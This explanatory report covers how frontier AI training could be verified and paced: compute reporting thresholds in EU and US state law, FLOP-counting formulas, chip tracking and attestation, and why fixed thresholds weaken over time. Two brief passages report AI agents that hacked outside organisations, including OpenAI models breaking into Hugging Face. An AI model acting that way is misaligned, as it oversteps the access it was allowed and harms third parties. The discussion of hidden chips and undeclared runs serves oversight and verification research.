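# Verifying and pacing frontier AI training: compute reporting, chip tracking and hardware controls

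## What there is to verify, and why it starts with computing power

Verifying AI training means using evidence that an outsider can check to establish facts about how a developer trains its models. Most of those facts concern computing power, or compute: how many specialised chips a company or country owns, where the chips are, what they are calculating, and how much computation went into a particular model. A regulator may want these facts because a law places duties on developers of the largest models. A state that restricts chip exports wants to know where the chips end up. Two rival states might accept a limit on training if each could see that the other was keeping to it.

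Keeping to such a limit is now called pacing. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

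"Pacing" is a loose term, and the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warns that it could cover many different policies. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a set level of capability. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) uses it to mean moving slower than full speed, either by cutting the share of compute that goes into research or by pausing. In both uses, developers hold their training or the growth of their models' capabilities to an agreed limit or rate.

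Verification is separate from pacing because it only establishes facts. An inspector can find a forbidden training run, but ending it takes a court order, a sanction or a rival's threat to start training again. Verification is also useful without pacing, for example to check the figures that a company reports under a disclosure law. But pacing between rivals depends on verification. In Gan's model, a country that holds back alone exposes itself to the other's progress, while both gain if both hold back. Each therefore stays in the agreement only while it could notice a secret advance in time to respond.

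### How a frontier model uses compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build one. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model (its weights) to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they refine the model with smaller, more specific datasets and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference.

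Pre-training used to account for most of the progress from one model to the next. The same survey finds that since the start of 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from using more compute when the model runs. This makes verification harder, because a rule that covers only pre-training misses a growing part of what makes a model capable.

All these activities run on the same kind of hardware. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a data-centre processor that performs many simple calculations in parallel, and a cluster is a group of these chips connected by a fast network so that they work as one machine. Gan divides a company's compute among serving customers, research on stronger models (capability research) and safety research, and assumes that a company at full speed puts half into capability research and 5 percent into safety. If the company cut the capability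 share to a quarter and sold the freed compute to customers, it would still own the same number of chips, and they might use as much electricity as before. A chip count can therefore establish the most a company could train, but finding out what it did train requires evidence of how it used the chips.

Rules about compute use two units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication, and a count of FLOP measures the total work in a training run. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster.

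A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at the speed threshold, running at full capacity, would reach the training threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training, so such a cluster would contain about 100,000 of them. A cluster a tenth the size could do the same work in about four months without crossing the speed threshold. A rule therefore needs a limit in FLOP to constrain the model and one in FLOP/s to constrain the machine. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the international survey.

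### Why compute, and not data or algorithms

Besides computing power, a model needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and a verifier could in principle monitor any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for monitoring compute by comparing the inputs on four properties.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling, and sits in an industrial building with a power supply to match. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one calculation is not available for another. Data and algorithms have neither feature once published, because anyone can copy them for free. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is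 quantifiable too, since an inspector can count chips and multiply by a known speed, whereas there is no good unit for a research team's talent. Finally, the supply chain for compute has very few firms in it.

Sastry and colleagues use their own judgement to rate each input and the trained model. Compute scores high on all four properties, and the table gives the ratings for three of them.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
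|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These authors want rules on development as well as on use, for the reason shown in the right-hand column. Few organisations can produce a frontier model, but one copy may run on a few dozen chips, and anyone who steals or publishes the model can spread copies anywhere. During training, the activity is still large enough to find.

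A handful of companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that calculates. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the logic, and TSMC also joins the memory and logic into one package.

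These steps differ in how useful they are for estimating the number of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic. Most advanced logic goes into phones, personal computers and other products, so a factory's wafer output is a poor guide to AI chip production. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging go almost entirely into AI chips. Someone who knew the output of the few plants that supply them could set a reasonable upper bound on the number of AI chips in the world.

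The concentration may not last. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, treats it as temporary because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Assessments of China's progress range from "generations behind" in lithography to near parity with recent Western chip designs. The leverage that concentration provides erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and holds until about 2036 in the optimistic one. New security functions inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread through the world's stock. These dates could be badly wrong, but they leave little time to spare for any plan that relies on redesigned chips. Methods that work on existing hardware do not have the same delay.

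### Who checks whom

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the party that claims to follow a rule the Prover and the party that checks the claim the Verifier. The paper is about states, but the terms fit companies just as well. Some verification is unilateral, with satellites and intelligence services observing a country without its help. This works for buildings and power lines but much less well for the calculations inside the buildings, so most proposals also need cooperative verification, where the Prover helps produce the evidence. The claims can be quite specific. Examples in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* include claims that certain compute is serving only inference, that the model running on it has passed agreed tests, or that training follows agreed code and data.

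How much the Verifier may see depends on who the two parties are. When they are a regulator and a developer in the same country, the law decides. The regulator can demand reports, send auditors and require cloud companies to hand over records of who rented which chips and for how long, subject to trade secrecy and customers' privacy. So far regulators have made little use of these powers. Ansari finds that the European Union's rules and the former US order relied on developers' own compute figures without an independent technical check, while Britain relied on voluntary testing.

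An exporting state has much less information. It knows what its companies sold and what the buyer wrote on the forms, but then the chip leaves its territory. Export controls assume that someone can confirm the end user after the sale, notice chips moving on through third countries, and stop a banned customer from renting the same computing power through the cloud. Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. However, the exporter usually needs to know only where the chip is and who is using it, and a buyer can reveal that without opening its code or data to a foreign government.

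Rival states want a lot of detail from each other but have little reason to provide it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would cap the FLOP in a training run, track chips and check what they are being used for. To confirm that a data centre is keeping to the cap, a Verifier might have to look at work that the host considers a military or commercial secret. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and propose a neutral data centre, built and guarded by both sides, where software examines the Prover's records and releases only the verdict. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that no such technology is necessary, because American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's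 AI companies, with broad physical access and the right to read internal messages and work logs.

Inspectors of that kind would be quicker to arrange than a jointly guarded data centre, and probably harder to fool about the general direction of a company's research. But the proposal depends on governments being alarmed enough to let a rival's officials read the correspondence of their most valuable firms. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume instead that states will use AI for intelligence and military work and will still want to keep that work secret. The disagreement is mostly about what governments would tolerate, which engineering cannot settle.

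The parties also differ in how well they can cheat. Ansari distinguishes commercial actors, who want to save on licences or avoid reporting; well-funded non-state groups in countries that don't interfere with them; and states, which have laboratories that can take a chip apart. A regulator deals mostly with commercial actors, an exporter with smugglers and sometimes the governments behind them, and a treaty partner with a state. Against companies and private groups, a safeguard is good enough if defeating it costs more than complying. Against a state, Ansari asks for tamper-evident chips rather than tamper-proof ones, so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find later. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors aim to detect a state's diversion of nuclear material, not physically prevent it.

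### Attestation

Several of the methods for checking chips depend on attestation, which lets a chip identify itself and its software to someone far away. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip and records the matching public key, which can be used to check the chip's signatures but not to forge them. When the chip starts up, it runs its built-in software (the firmware) only if that software carries the manufacturer's signature. A verifier then sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed message containing that number, its identity and a short digest of the software it has loaded. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an old reply won't pass. The H100 already has the fused key, the signed firmware and the signed reports, as Ansari notes, though Nvidia built them for customers sharing a cloud, not to resist physical tampering by the chip's owner. A valid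 reply shows that a chip holding a particular key loaded particular software, but it provides no information about chips that never reply.

### Three parts of the task

Chips that never reply are one part of a larger problem that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide into three. Their starting point is that wherever there is enough compute to break an agreement, that compute must be under monitoring. The agreement sets the amount, in FLOP or FLOP/s, and the Verifier then has to do the following:

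- Keep monitored chips within the rules. This succeeds if no monitored facility breaks the agreement.
- Bring new chips under monitoring. This succeeds if every new chip that could contribute to a violation goes from the factory into a monitored facility.
- Find hidden chips. This succeeds if no facility above the threshold remains unknown.

If monitoring leaves doubts about a known facility, a drastic fallback is to cut its power. If tracking new chips fails, governments can take the equally drastic step of halting production at the handful of plants involved. No such fallback exists for hidden chips, because nobody can switch off a data centre without knowing where it is, and smaller facilities are harder to find. Tracking new chips makes the search easier, because hidden stocks then stop growing and the Verifier has to find only chips that already existed when the agreement began.

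Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention went to making sure monitored chips comply with the rules. Technical research can have the same imbalance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to collect raw evidence of how a cluster uses its compute, but treats undeclared compute as entirely out of scope. The three-part scheme is also incomplete, because it covers only technical feasibility and leaves out consumer graphics chips. Harack and colleagues warn that the best of those chips are nearly as capable as AI chips.

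To estimate how much might be hidden today, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million are somewhere in China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Most of that million is probably in ordinary commercial use, spread among many owners. But if the chips were all of the H100's class and had a single owner, they would fill ten clusters of the size that had to be reported under the old US order.

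## Reporting thresholds and how training compute is counted

Most laws on frontier AI set a threshold for training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Requirements to notify a regulator, publish a safety plan or report accidents apply mainly to developers whose models exceed it. Such a threshold is appealing because developers can tell before training starts whether a model will exceed it, without waiting to see what the model can do. But it works only if everyone counts compute the same way, and so far developers do the counting themselves.

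### The thresholds in law

The European Union has the lowest threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and classes such a model as posing a systemic risk. The company that puts the model on the EU market (the "provider") must then evaluate it, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Lighter duties on documentation and copyright begin at about 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, images or video.

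Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider estimates a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the compute it actually uses, because later training can still bring the total above the threshold. A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

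*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that these rules can apply even to a model that a company keeps in-house. The Commission's examples include a model used only internally, for processes essential to a service the company sells in the EU. It is less clear whether the rules cover a model used only for the company's own research.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, have a model withdrawn from the market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the Commission department in charge, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers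 from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. By October the Commission was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

California's threshold is ten times higher. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Some duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which the compliance company Secure Privacy describes as those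 with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties. Goodwin's list does not include reporting a compute figure to the state, and each developer determines for itself whether its training compute exceeds the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act has the same 10^26 threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted a third law, SB 315, in mid-2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions in the three laws nearly identical, but only Illinois requires large developers to undergo an independent audit.

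The federal government could still override all three. KPMG (2026) warns that some state AI laws may be challenged under Executive Order 14365, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Congress is the larger threat. In June 2026 two House members circulated a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports. A Senate draft from September would also displace state law (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Any of these that have not passed will lapse in early January 2027, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers takes over.

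The federal government had its own reporting rules from October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, until January 2025, when President Trump revoked it. The order set thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model, 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster whose chips were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. It also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs by them. Ansari takes the order to show that such reporting is administratively workable for both developers and cloud companies. That seems fair for developers but overstated for cloud companies, because the Commerce Department had proposed but not finalised the detailed cloud rules when the order ended.

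### Counting from the model

One way to count training compute starts with the size of the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model, mostly its weights) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. In training, the algorithm then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about 4 FLOP more. The total is therefore roughly

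C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters (5×10^11) that trains on 20 trillion tokens (2×10^13) takes 6 × 5×10^11 × 2×10^13 = 6×10^25 FLOP. That is six times the EU threshold and a little over half of California's.

Training compute depends as much on the amount of data as on the size of the model. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5×10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3×10^23 FLOP.

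The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network, so for these P has to be the number of parameters used per token. Using the total number of parameters can overstate the compute several times over.

The formula also leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which increases with the length of the passage that the model reads at once. The Commission lets developers ignore this computation if the model has far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage, a test that practically any language model passes. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the guidelines cite applies the test to the model's width, the number of values it holds for each token, which is much smaller than its parameter count. By that paper's calculation,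 a model 16,000 values wide uses about 4 percent more computation than the formula predicts on passages of 8,000 tokens, and about twice the predicted amount on passages of 200,000. Developers do most pre-training on shorter passages, so the error is usually small, but it could matter for a model close to a threshold.

### Counting from the hardware

The other way is to work out how much arithmetic the chips did:

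C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips reach on average. Ten thousand H100s with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40 percent utilisation together run at 4×10^18 FLOP/s. They reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and 10^26 in about 290 days. Training the model with 500 billion parameters would take them 174 days. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

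Job logs or cloud invoices give the number of chips and the time, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Utilisation is harder to determine. Engineers commonly calculate it by dividing 6 × P × D by the number of operations the chips could have done at full speed. A hardware count that uses this value will exactly match the model count, even if the model count is wrong. An independent count needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as measurements on the chips or experience with similar runs. The European Commission assumes 50 percent in its examples.

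### What goes into the total

Using either formula requires deciding which compute to count toward the model. The European Commission says providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. Its rules for the 10^25 threshold are as follows.

| Use of compute | Counts towards the total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the weights | Yes |
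| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad behaviour) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
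| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. Generating it can take more compute than training on it. A model with 500 billion parameters uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, so generating 10 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP, equal to the EU threshold. If the developer keeps the best tenth and trains a model of the same size on it, that training takes about 3×10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule the developer counts both, but an outsider who sees only the final dataset would miss most of the total.

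In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Because the larger model's training compute does not count toward the smaller model's total, a distilled model can stay well below 10^25 FLOP even if much of its ability comes from a training run many times that size. Distillation is one of several ways the link between compute and capability is weakening.

The Commission excludes compute that helps only through the lessons people draw from it. By that logic, a failed run does not count if the developer starts again from scratch. If the developer instead resumes from an earlier saved copy of the weights, the compute used up to that copy still counts, because its results are still in the model. To apply this rule, a verifier needs to know which saved copy became the final model.

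Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem, because the model has to produce many attempts at a task before the algorithm can adjust the weights. The compute used for the adjustments plainly counts. The Commission does not mention the attempts, but they look like private data that the model generated for its own training, in which case the rule on synthetic data would cover them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California's definition explicitly includes reinforcement learning, along with fine-tuning and "other material modifications". Under either rule, 6 × P × D is a poor guide, because it assumes one forward and one backward pass per token, whereas a model may write many attempts that lead to no adjustment.

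An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who switches to 8-bit arithmetic therefore reports the same FLOP for the same model and data, but finishes training in about half the time. Anyone who calculates the total from the hardware needs to know which precision the run used, or the result may be wrong by a factor of two. California's wording also covers integer arithmetic, which the EU threshold does not mention.

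Under the EU guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 6×10^25 FLOP model, that limit is 2×10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use nearly twice the systemic-risk threshold to modify such a model without becoming responsible for the result, and several companies could do so in turn. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the limit for a systemic-risk model falls to a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. The Commission expects few modifications to reach either limit for now.

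Because providers have to estimate compute before they train, the Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that expects to use 9×10^24 FLOP could end up using 1.17×10^25 and still have made an acceptable estimate, although it would have to notify the Commission once it saw that the total would exceed the EU threshold of 10^25. The margin is a bigger problem for the largest models, because 30 percent of 10^26 FLOP is 3×10^25, enough to train a model at three times the EU threshold.

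### Comparing the two counts

A verifier with access to both sets of figures can check one against the other. Suppose a developer declares the model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens and says it trained on 10,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, that should have taken 174 days. If the logs show the cluster working for 250 days, the same utilisation implies about 8.6×10^25 FLOP, which is 2.6×10^25 more than the declared run needed. Utilisation may really have been 28 percent, or the developer may have restarted the run, generated synthetic data, carried out experiments or trained a second model without declaring it. The verifier cannot tell which from the mismatch alone, but can ask what the cluster was doing for the extra 76 days.

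A run can also look too short for the declared chips. To finish the same model in 100 days with 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would have needed 69 percent utilisation, well above what large runs usually reach. With 8-bit arithmetic, the figure drops to a believable 35 percent. If the developer did use 16-bit arithmetic, it probably had undeclared chips, or the model or dataset is smaller than it claims.

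One of the European Commission's examples shows how far apart the counts can be. A language model with 1 billion parameters used 370,000 hours of H100 time, which the Commission converts to 6.5×10^23 FLOP by assuming 50 percent utilisation. For 6 × P × D to give the same answer, the model would have had to train on about 108 trillion tokens, but no other language model in the Commission's list trained on more than 36 trillion. More likely, utilisation was far below 50 percent, or many of those hours went on something other than updating this model. The Commission gives no token count for the model, so it is impossible to tell from the guidelines alone.

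Two counts of training compute that agree are reassuring only if they come from separate evidence. If both come from the developer's logs, they will still match when the developer leaves a secret run out of those logs. To find that run, the verifier has to start from all of the developer's chips, including those the developer did not connect with any declared model.

### What regulators can check today

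A regulator can establish some of these numbers without relying on the developer. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can count the parameters. A cloud company's invoices show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and electricity records give a rough idea of when a data centre was busy. But the number of training tokens, the utilisation, the amount of discarded synthetic data and the number of failed runs are in the developer's records. If the model is closed and was trained in the developer's own data centre, the regulator has to rely on those records for nearly all the numbers.

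The EU's AI Office can now request those records and fine a provider that supplies incorrect ones. Its power to evaluate models is less useful here, because tests measure what a model can do, not how much compute was used to train it. The office is also small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people.

The AI Office also has to know when to ask for information. After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the Member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026). A regulator that learns of a break-in from a blog post would have little chance of noticing a training run that nobody mentions. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and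 whistleblowers, who may be its best source on undeclared runs.

In November, three civil society groups and several researchers wrote to EU leaders about the same weakness. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use and evaluation results.

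American states have less information, since a developer that considers itself below 10^26 operations may never contact them. Illinois's audits come closest to an outside check, and an auditor with access to training records could in principle repeat both counts. But the law requires audits only of large frontier developers, so it covers only companies that already accept they are over the threshold.

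### How many models are over the line

Independent researchers estimate training compute with the same two formulas, using published parameter and token counts when available and reports about clusters otherwise. For many closed models they have neither, so they must infer a figure from cost or performance. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models, from 12 developers, trained with over 10^25 FLOP, the first being GPT-4, released in March 2023. Far fewer had reached 10^26 FLOP.

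Both numbers will be higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. The ranges are wide because small changes in how fast training runs are assumed to grow have a large effect on how many models exceed a fixed threshold.

Outside counts like these could also help with enforcement. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. If researchers estimate a model's training compute at well above 10^25 FLOP but the model is not on the list, either their estimate is wrong, the Commission has granted an exemption, or the developer failed to notify the Commission.

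## Why a fixed compute threshold loses its grip

A compute threshold relies on three correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that all three correlations are imperfect. Some abilities appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and the danger also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. They call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", but still argue for using it.

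How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. A law that uses 10^25 FLOP to decide which developers must file reports fails when dangerous models are trained with less compute. An agreement that bans training above 10^25 FLOP has the further problem that every gain in efficiency raises the capability it allows.

### Better algorithms and data

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, because their methods and data improve. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would then allow a model that would have taken 2.7×10^26 FLOP when the cap began. To keep the original limit on capability, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 3.7×10^23 FLOP.

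The true rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of 10× a year for all training, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between 2× and 50×. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated 3× a year for pre-training alone, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5× to 64×.

Most of these estimates compare the training compute of older and newer released models that perform about equally well. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so there are few data points and some of the results are absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. That would imply a fivefold gain every month, or about 240 million-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead fits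 a statistical model to families of related models. It finds gains of 5× a year using the Llama family and 4× using Llama 2, but the intervals still run from 1× or 2× up to 10×.

Experiments give lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the improvements from a small modern language model one at a time. Most had each saved less than half the compute. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several scales. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8× for weak models to 29× for better ones. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the combined gain since 2012 was 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data accounted for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic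 scale.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined published model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed by 12×, and better designs cut it by 3.7×. Together, the two gave a measured gain of 1.57× a year. Patel and Han expect large models to benefit less from carefully chosen data, and note that many design changes mainly made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure.

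The table applies four of these rates to the same cap.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | What a 10^25 FLOP cap admits after three years, in FLOP at the original efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small models | 1.57× | 3.9×10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1× | 9.3×10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training | 3× | 2.7×10^26 |
| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10× | 10^28 |

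Part of the dispute is whether these rates would continue under a cap. If most of the gain comes from running a few good ideas at ever larger scale, then stopping the growth in compute also slows the growth in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers may fail to recognise a valuable idea until they try it at scale. If so, a fixed cap would stay effective for longer than the historical rates suggest. However, their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Ho also observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data was responsible. It would be unwise to design a treaty assuming that a cap stops algorithmic progress.

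The price of AI is falling even faster. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, but that figure also reflects cheaper hardware, more efficient ways of running models and changes in what companies charge. Estimates also vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a 24.5-fold annual fall on one mathematics benchmark and a 3.2-fold fall on another.

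A model can have a lower price even if it took more compute to train. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, developers train some models on up to 100 times more data than would make the best use of the training budget, because a small model that has seen a lot of data is cheap to run. It would therefore be wrong to adjust a limit on training by using 13 instead of 3 in the example above, which would give a factor of about 2,200 after three years instead of 27.

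### Reinforcement learning and inference

A model can give better answers without a change to its weights if it reasons at length before answering, or makes many attempts and picks the best. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) cites estimates that such techniques improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the gain from the first reasoning models was equivalent to using about 10 times the training compute on tests of science and mathematics. By that measure, a reasoning model trained with 10^25 FLOP would score about as well on those tests as a non-reasoning model trained with 10^26.

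Much of reasoning models' skill comes from reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. A regulator counting only pre-training would have recorded one large training run for three generations of flagship models.

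In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, since fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total and rarely more than 14 percent. That advice is out of date. Laws in force in the EU and California already count reinforcement learning, so careful accounting is the remedy for this part of the problem.

Compute used at inference is harder to include, because customers decide how much to use after the model is finished. They also have more available each year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower than the level that causes concern, to leave room for later improvements. That margin would cover the gain from the first reasoning models but not the top of the range Hooker cites, and further gains would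 require a new margin.

### Distillation from a stronger model

According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. At that ratio, a student of a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP would need 6×10^24 FLOP. The teacher would be above both the EU and California thresholds, and the student would be below both. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio is only a rough guide to what a frontier developer could achieve.

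Distillation usually helps a developer catch up with a stronger model rather than overtake it. Someone still has to train that stronger model, the teacher, in a run that exceeds the threshold. A compute threshold therefore gives a regulator early warning of new capabilities, but it is no longer a good guide to who has them. If a developer trained its student model on outputs from a rival's public service, its own compute records would not show the teacher's training. The evidence would be in the rival's customer logs.

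Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes the European Commission's power to designate models by capability as a partial answer. This power helps only after someone has tested the student model, and it doesn't help an agreement whose only limit is a number of FLOP.

### Narrow models

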